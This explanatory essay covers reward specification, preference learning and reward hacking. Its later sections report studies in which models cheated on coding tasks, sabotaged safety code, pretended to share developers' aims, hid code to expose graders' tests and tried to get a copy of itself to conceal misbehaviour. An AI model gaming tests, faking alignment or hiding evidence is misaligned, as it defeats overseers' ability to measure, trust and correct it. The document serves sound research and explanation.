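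In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths on the way, and her reward function works well for those. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. Inverse reward design has four steps:

1. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward function in the environment she had in mind.
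2. It considers many possible true rewards and calculates how good that behaviour would be under each of them.
3. It assigns more probability to the true rewards that would have made Alice's reward function a sensible one to write.
4. In the new environment, it chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards.

The second and third steps use the formula

P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

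Here w̃ is the written reward and w is a possible true reward. φ̃ lists what the robot would encounter in Alice's environment if it followed w̃, such as the number of steps on grass, and w·φ̃ is how much that would be worth if w were the true reward. P(w) is the probability of w before the robot considers Alice's reward, and β measures how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done under w, so that a possible reward doesn't become more probable just because it scores everything highly.

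Alice's environment has no lava, so the value of lava does not affect w·φ̃. Her reward function therefore gives the robot evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, but none about lava.

The fourth step is necessary because an average would hide this uncertainty. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, each move subtracts 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava tile being worth +10, 0 or −10. A four-move route across one lava tile is worth 6 on average, and a six-move route around it is worth 4, so a robot that maximised the average would drive into the lava. In the worst case, the short route is worth −4 and the long one is worth 4, so a robot that maximised the worst-case value would go around.

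The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar tile that contained a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this drawback and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things.

They tested the method on grid maps, with lava on about 5% of each test map and none in training. Given a separate sensor reading for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided a simple form of reward hacking, in which lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another. A robot that took the reward literally might head for the lava, but this robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

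In a harder version, the robot had no reading for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each tile. The method still worked when the reward was a simple function of those measurements. It did considerably worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every tile into grass, dirt or target. The cautious robot then had to find a simple function of the raw measurements that matched the behaviour this reward produced, and work out how uncertain to be about it. The robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier could easily mistake a lava tile for a target.

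Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer had in mind. In Booth and colleagues' experiment with hunger and thirst, many participants wrote rewards that described the wrong task, which suggests that the assumption is optimistic. If a designer wrote a reward that made standing at the water forever optimal, the method would tend to infer that the designer wanted this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic mistakes by designers.

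### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts more or less optimally. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer that she values coffee.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot with its owner. First, the robot could learn to get coffee for itself, when it should help its owner get coffee. Second, an owner who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is.

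They therefore describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot:

1. At the start, the human knows what she wants, represented by θ. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ is.
2. At each step, both choose an action and see what the other has done.
3. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on θ.
4. The robot updates its beliefs about θ, and the game continues.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither receives a reward for the teaching or learning itself.

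In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, as its estimate, and makes 90 staples. The total value is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92.

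If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own turn. But the robot then infers that she has no strong preference, so it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was maximising the value of her own turn would expect one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5.

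Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this on a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot behaved better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. It learned best when it expected the human to be slightly unreliable. If it expected perfection, too many rewards could explain the same behaviour. However, the teacher in these experiments was a program. The optimal solution also requires the human and the robot to agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers say is clearly infeasible in practice.

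A more serious limitation is that the framework assumes the robot will always try to maximise the human's reward, even while it is uncertain about θ. Training might not produce an agent with this aim. Like the CoinRun agent, an agent trained to help people could learn the wrong goal, such as pursuing some sign of satisfaction that had always accompanied real help.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

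Inverse reinforcement learning has had little influence on how developers train chatbots. In *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert calls it "oddly absent" from chatbot training. Developers instead adopted a method in which people answer much simpler questions.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using three processes that ran at the same time:

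1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model learns to predict these judgements.

The third process uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

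P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A. If the totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will choose the first. The Elo system for rating chess players similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if she chooses the first clip and 1.31 if she chooses the second. Each surprising choice therefore pushes the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Adding the same amount to both totals does not change the prediction, so the rewards have no natural zero.

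People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Without this assumption, if someone mistakenly chose a clip whose predicted total reward was 10 lower than the other's, the loss would be about 10. With it, the loss is about 3, so training doesn't have to distort the reward model's other predictions to fit one mistake.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the task's original reward, possibly because people gave credit for progress. Collecting comparisons throughout training also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, a danger the next section covers.

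Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developed this into a research programme that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, which they find plausible because most people can learn what others want. The other is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. For tasks that are too complex for people to judge alone, they propose that agents already trained in this way should help people evaluate the next agent. (Silver and Sutton have since argued that human judgement limits what such systems can achieve, a claim that a later section examines.)

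An agent can learn to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Leike and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for.

Chatbot developers use the same formula but compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) still presents this formula as the basis of learning from preferences in robotics, and Lambert says almost everyone working on language models trains on pairwise comparisons. Lambert and colleagues chose the name "reward model" because developers use the model as a training target, not as an accurate representation of human values.

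Reward modelling therefore puts only part of Russell's proposal into practice. The agent gets an objective learned from people, but no information about how uncertain that objective is. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and used the disagreements between them to decide which clips to show people. But the agent received only the models' average, and as the lava example shows, an agent that maximises an average ignores the uncertainty behind it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a version of the cooperative game in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences. But their agent lacks the uncertainty about its objective that gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to let itself be switched off.

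### Telling mistakes from preferences

All these methods need some assumption about how people make mistakes. Russell gives the example of someone who loses a game of chess. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018 that choices do not identify preferences without assumptions about human error. In the extreme case, someone who always chooses what she likes best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always chooses what she likes least, so observing their choices cannot tell them apart.

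The Bradley-Terry formula has the same problem. If β now measures how reliably people choose what is better for them, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

The choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so they can't be used to estimate the two separately. Suppose that people choose the safer of two medicines 73% of the time, and the clearer of two labels 73% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both will estimate both differences in reward at about 1. But if people are much worse at judging medicines, so that β is 0.2 for those choices, the difference between the medicines should be 5. An agent that had to trade safety for clarity would then undervalue safety by a factor of five, and more comparisons would not correct the error.

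A robot's mistaken assumptions about human error also affect whether it defers. The robot that was 99% sure its action was good would defer to a human who errs 1% of the time. If it wrongly believed she errs 3% of the time, it would act without asking.

Russell replies that machines will have to take account of how people actually think. People can't calculate every consequence, and they organise their lives around larger plans that a single action may not reveal. Researchers could also measure how often people err on questions with known answers, although that works only where everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann's point rules out learning what people want from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with reasonable assumptions. People understand each other this way all the time, helped by having similar minds. A machine would need to get its assumptions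 from its designers or from data.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences may be the wrong thing to aim for, even if a machine could learn them perfectly. They suggest that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on. For example, a pupil may prefer a tutor that does her homework, but a tutor's role is to help her learn.

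Preferences are also less stable than a reward function implies. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert explains that a reward function returns the same number whenever the same thing happens, while people's preferences change over time, even during a series of comparisons. How the options appear on a screen can also affect their choices. He gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no factual answer, unlike the question of who is president. In his lecture, he says that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold for human feedback.

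A minority of economists doubt that anyone can measure preferences, because people have preferences about their preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't.

Russell himself worries about how preferences change. People are born without most of the preferences they will have as adults, and a machine meant to satisfy someone's preferences has to choose between those she has now and those she will have in ten years. Changing her preferences might also be easier for the machine than satisfying them.

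Defenders of preferences can reply that Russell's definition of preferences covers complete futures, including their risks, and not only which of two poems a person likes. The pupil's preferences about her whole future can include learning mathematics and not being manipulated. On this account, her request is just poor evidence of what she wants. This is a good reply, but it makes preferences much harder to learn, because nobody can show a person two complete futures and ask her to pick one.

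Standards for roles raise a similar difficulty, since somebody has to judge whether the machine has met them. Comparisons could still help with that. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for the people who rated answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contained pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Those raters were applying a company's standards at least as much as expressing their own tastes, so in practice the two targets may differ mainly in who writes the instructions. Lambert notes that outsiders generally can't check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

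### When people disagree

If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. It would give the same result for a single person who chose A 60% of the time because she found the decision difficult. The difference in reward therefore doesn't show whether people disagreed or were undecided. A chatbot that maximised this reward would give everyone answer A.

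The comparisons also don't record how much people care. If each of the 60 gains 1 from answer A and each of the 40 loses 5, the total loss exceeds the total gain by 140, but the reward model will still score A higher. Some developers have asked raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Raters for early versions of Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale. However, Lambert says developers usually reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

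Better data would not fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Theorists can avoid this result by assuming that they can compare one person's gains with another's losses, as the last example did. But it is unclear how to measure gains and losses on a common scale, and two people who benefit equally from an outcome may rate it differently, one giving it seven out of eight and the other five.

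Russell treats combining different people's preferences as an open problem, including what to do about the preferences of evil people. Researchers have extended the cooperative game to several humans, but someone still has to decide how much weight each of them gets. Lambert co-wrote a 2024 paper arguing that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, when they combine feedback from people who disagree.

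Other researchers are working on reward models that adapt to individual users. This would help with matters that affect only the user, such as how long an answer should be, but not with decisions that affect several people, such as how warm to keep a shared office. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that these questions are important but avoided them by considering only one agent and one user.

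## What happens when the reward is slightly wrong

Designers usually end up with a proxy reward that differs in some way from the intended goal, whether they write the reward by hand or learn it from people's comparisons. The capability view and the value-tracking view differ most over how much this matters.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a reward that leaves out some of the things a person cares about. In their model, the person always prefers more of each thing, but resources are limited, so a robot cannot keep increasing all of them. The robot keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can go.

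Suppose an AI system draws up a school's timetable, dividing 100 teaching hours a month into *a* hours for exam subjects and *b* hours for everything else. The true value of a timetable is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The reward counts only *a*. The last column of the table shows what happens if the true value is ln *a* + ln *b* instead.

| Exam hours (the reward) | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
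|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 10 | no lower limit |

At first the school benefits, because it was teaching too few exam subjects. Past 50 hours, the true value falls while the reward continues to rise, and past 90 hours the school is worse off than when it started. With square roots, the true value falls no lower than 10. With logarithms, it drops by another 2.3 each time the remaining hours shrink by a factor of ten, so the loss has no limit. Square roots are a reasonable model for things people can manage without, such as art lessons, and logarithms for necessities, such as food.

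Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Under their conditions, optimising any fixed reward that leaves something out will eventually push the true value below any given level, whichever things the reward includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The main condition is, roughly, that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when more of the same thing brings less and less benefit, or when each increase requires giving up more than the last. The theorem also requires that something the reward omits can fall far enough. Art lessons can't fall below zero hours, which is why the loss with square roots is limited.

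If the true value were a + b, every timetable would be worth 100, so these conditions would fail and the flawed reward would do no harm.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, which can be a very long way off. Suppose the omitted subjects matter much less, so that the true value is 0.99 ln a + 0.01 ln b. The loss still has no limit in theory. But starting from 10 exam hours, the system would have to cut the other subjects to about 10⁻⁹⁷ hours before the school was worse off than at the start. The harm from an omission therefore depends on how important the omitted thing is and how hard the agent optimises.

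The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each has a score, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each score at 5. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises both to about 7.1 and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. Designers might well choose this reward, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

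### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can be sure that improving a policy according to the proxy will never make it worse in truth. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

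J₁ and J₂ are the returns each policy can expect under the two reward functions. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Failing to clean the kitchen loses a true value of 1, which can cancel the gain from cleaning another room but can't exceed it. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which has a true value of 2.

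The result changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. Under the proxy reward for the attic and the bedroom, they earn 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Even this proxy is hackable, because it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that if the agent may use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights change smoothly with the policy's probabilities. If the proxy gives two policies the same return and the true reward does not, a small change in the probabilities will produce a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

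The problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, some imperfect but useful proxy is always unhackable.

This seems to rule out the common hope that a designer could reward a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without describing everything people value. If the true reward covers all of someone's values, a reward for clean dishes is a hackable proxy for it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must either encode broad human values or risk being hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before anyone uses it.

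But the theorem shows only that a badly ranked pair exists, and that pair might never come up in training. For example, a reward for washing dishes would rank a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty below one that washed them, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find the first policy. Skalse and colleagues give this example and call their definition "arguably too strict". They also say that nobody has rigorously established the claim by Bostrom and others that even a slight error in a reward could be catastrophic.

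*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the school's original timetable is the base policy, moving from 50 to 90 exam hours is wasteful but isn't hacking, while going beyond 90 is hacking. This definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a system at all, because it compares the system with what they would have without it.

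### Confusing means with ends

A designer can also go wrong by rewarding a useful step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a healthier ice cream would serve her better.

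One might expect that rewarding useful steps would simply lead an agent to complete tasks as people do. Marklund and colleagues show that it can lead to the worst possible behaviour, using an environment with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
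- In the goal state, the reward is a large number, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the most it can earn. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of +1 instead of −1 because it is on the way to the goal.

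| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving on to the goal | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stop in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

The agent earns more proxy reward by stopping one step short of the goal and staying there forever than by reaching it. The goal is worth 100 points, but an error of 2 points is enough to make the worst policy optimal under the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value, where value means the return to expect from a state:

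proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

In the example with M = 100, the agent gets stuck once β is a little over 2%. It can be proved that, however small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal under the proxy.

Learning the reward from comparisons can easily produce this mixture. Someone comparing two short clips of a game may choose the one that ends with the player near the treasure, because she expects the player to reach it soon. The usual reward model is built on the assumption that she is judging only what happened in the clips, so it assigns reward to being near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true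 reward and the value function.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes one proposed solution, which is to model people's choices between clips as depending on both the reward within a clip and the value of where it ends, and to learn the two separately. Another way to avoid the problem is potential shaping, which gives credit for reaching the top of the ladder but none for staying there.

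This kind of error is also a problem for the capability view, because an agent that can earn a high reward by standing on a ladder doesn't need to learn the rest of the game.

Marklund and colleagues proved their main result only for the three-state example, and they say their definition of the mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the most rewarding states but can easily remain in a promising state that is unrewarding in itself. One example might be an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who practise resisting their compulsions for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model learned to assign value to each short success, and a cured patient no longer needed therapy, the system could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

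### Experiments with flawed reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how the true score changes as a language model gets better at satisfying a flawed reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs.

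They then optimised against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constant α represents the early gains, and β represents the damage from optimising too much (this β is unrelated to Marklund's). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks when choosing the best of about 150 answers and returns to its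 starting level when choosing the best of about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the proxy score overstates the improvement. The first is noise. If half the variation in the proxy's scores is random, only about half of any apparent gain is real. With the simplest kinds of noise, though, the true score would still rise, but more slowly. They attribute the fall in the true score to the second reason, which is that some answers are unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

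Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from the original, but this worked no better than stopping early.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that more capable agents exploit errors more severely. When the researchers replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But they tested only two sizes, and they warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that their results might not hold for models that could.

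Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The improvement over the original model grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is small, it limits the improvement. Once K exceeds log M, allowing the model to move further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. They derived the formula from a simplified mathematical model and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

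Log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Doubling it from its level at 300,000 comparisons would take 90 billion comparisons (300,000²), and would raise the limit on improvement by only about 41%. More feedback of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make a reward accurate enough for much stronger optimisation.

Both studies used another model's output as the ground truth, so neither measures the additional error from people preferring answers that merely look right.

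### What models learn from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, studied whether a flaw in the reward can affect behaviour outside the task where it occurs. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became more likely to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

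The most informative result came from telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly didn't appear. The reward was the same, so the difference must have come from what the model learned about itself or its situation from earning that reward. This is related to goal misgeneralisation, although here the reward was also faulty. A theorem that compares only returns can't capture this effect, since a loophole that does little damage on the programming task may do more elsewhere.

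The researchers deliberately gave the model the knowledge and opportunities to cheat, so the study does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But the model learned to cheat from the reward, whereas the models in *School of Reward Hacks* imitated written examples of cheating.

Reward hacking has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried in June to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

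| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

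A score on these tasks is itself a proxy for the ability to do software work. Counting the exploits as successes overstates that ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Finding a hidden test suite also takes some skill. A high reward can therefore be evidence of a model's ability without indicating that it did what anyone wanted.

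METR's results come from a test in which the model received no reward, so they do not show that training caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

### When finding and fixing errors works

Developers can reply that they keep watching what an agent does and correct the reward when something goes wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

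Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own results support this reply. They changed their model so that the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then replace the reward or switch the robot off. At each check, she rewards whatever would currently benefit her most. In the school example, she would start by rewarding exam hours, since there are only 10. If she checked after every 20 hours moved, she would see exam hours reach 30 and then 50, the best point, and stop the system there. If the system moved 85 hours between checks, she would next see 95 exam hours and a true value of 12.0, below the 12.6 she started with.

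Their guarantee therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often a person checks on it. It also assumes that the robot destroys things only in exchange for some reward. Without that assumption, the robot could do unlimited damage for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The robot must not interfere with the person's ability to correct it, and she must be able to see everything she cares about, including what was too hard to put into the reward. If she can't measure a community's well-being, for example, she won't notice it falling between checks.

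Retraining a reward model follows the same principle. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k, so going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. The new rounds would not remove the part of the error that comes from noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a proof that a method for correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense. The optimal policy for the corrected reward then does at least as well as the policy the developer started with, though it could still be much worse than the best possible policy.

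These methods should work well for a chatbot whose answers are too long, because the error is easy to see, it does little harm before someone notices it, and the developer can add examples of good short answers. The methods are less suited to errors that come from how the reward is learned. If the makers of the AI therapist stopped it from repeating the one-minute exercise, it might find another early step to repeat, because the reward model would still treat means as ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore want a method that addresses the cause instead of a separate fix for each bad behaviour. Van Roy suggests that the agent should keep learning about the reward as it acts, especially when a mistake would do serious harm.

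Correcting a model can also make its remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model cheats in 100 ways and its developers can detect 90 of them. If they train it to stop using those 90, the detected rate of cheating falls to zero, but the other 10 still earn a high reward. The developers can't tell from the detected rate whether the model has become honest.

METR raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the visible cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something more dangerous. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, because such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. But the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR might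 be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

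## Rewards from the world or from human judgement

Reward models, and the methods for repairing them, depend on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this dependence will stop AI systems from becoming much better than people. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years, and to get their rewards from measurements of what their actions achieve. Steven Byrnes replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agreeing with much of their forecast but rejecting their plan for controlling the agents. This exchange is the closest the two views of reward have come to a direct debate, because both sides discuss the same kind of agent and the same rewards.

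### Why human judgement might limit an agent

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that connects to a user's fitness tracker and follows her sleep, activity and diet for months. Suppose she asks it to improve her fitness, and its developer trains it much like a chatbot. The assistant proposes exercise plans, and an expert scores each one before anyone has tried it and seen the consequences. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement.

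Suppose the expert gives a jogging plan 8 out of 10 and an unusual plan of short sprints 4 out of 10, but jogging would improve the user's fitness by 5% and sprints by 9%. The assistant will learn to recommend jogging, and further training will only make it do so more consistently. It can't discover that sprints work better, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the user. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance.

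"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a similar point about the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world. An agent that learns only to match expert answers cannot do this.

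Their best recent evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that in 2024 became the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks whether each formal proof is valid. A correct proof counted even if no mathematician would have thought its approach promising.

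Agents trained on human feedback can probably achieve more than Silver and Sutton suggest. They write at one point that such agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, but their argument shows only that the agents cannot go beyond what people recognise as good. As Leike and colleagues pointed out, judging a result is often easier than producing it. A fitness expert might immediately see the merit of a plan she would never have thought of. Relying on people to judge plans in advance is more limiting when good and bad plans look alike until someone tries them, which must be common in fitness and medicine.

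### What makes a reward grounded

A grounded reward is a signal that comes from the environment and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. The fitness assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, how long she sleeps and how active she is. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent that designs materials could use strength measurements from a simulator. Silver and Sutton list more than 20 kinds of signal, including profit, error rates, crop yields and "likes".

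Human feedback can also be grounded if it reports the consequences of an action, such as how tired a user feels after a workout or whether a cake someone ate was tasty. An expert's rating of the workout or the recipe in advance is not grounded, because the consequences haven't happened yet. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are a large part of that experience.

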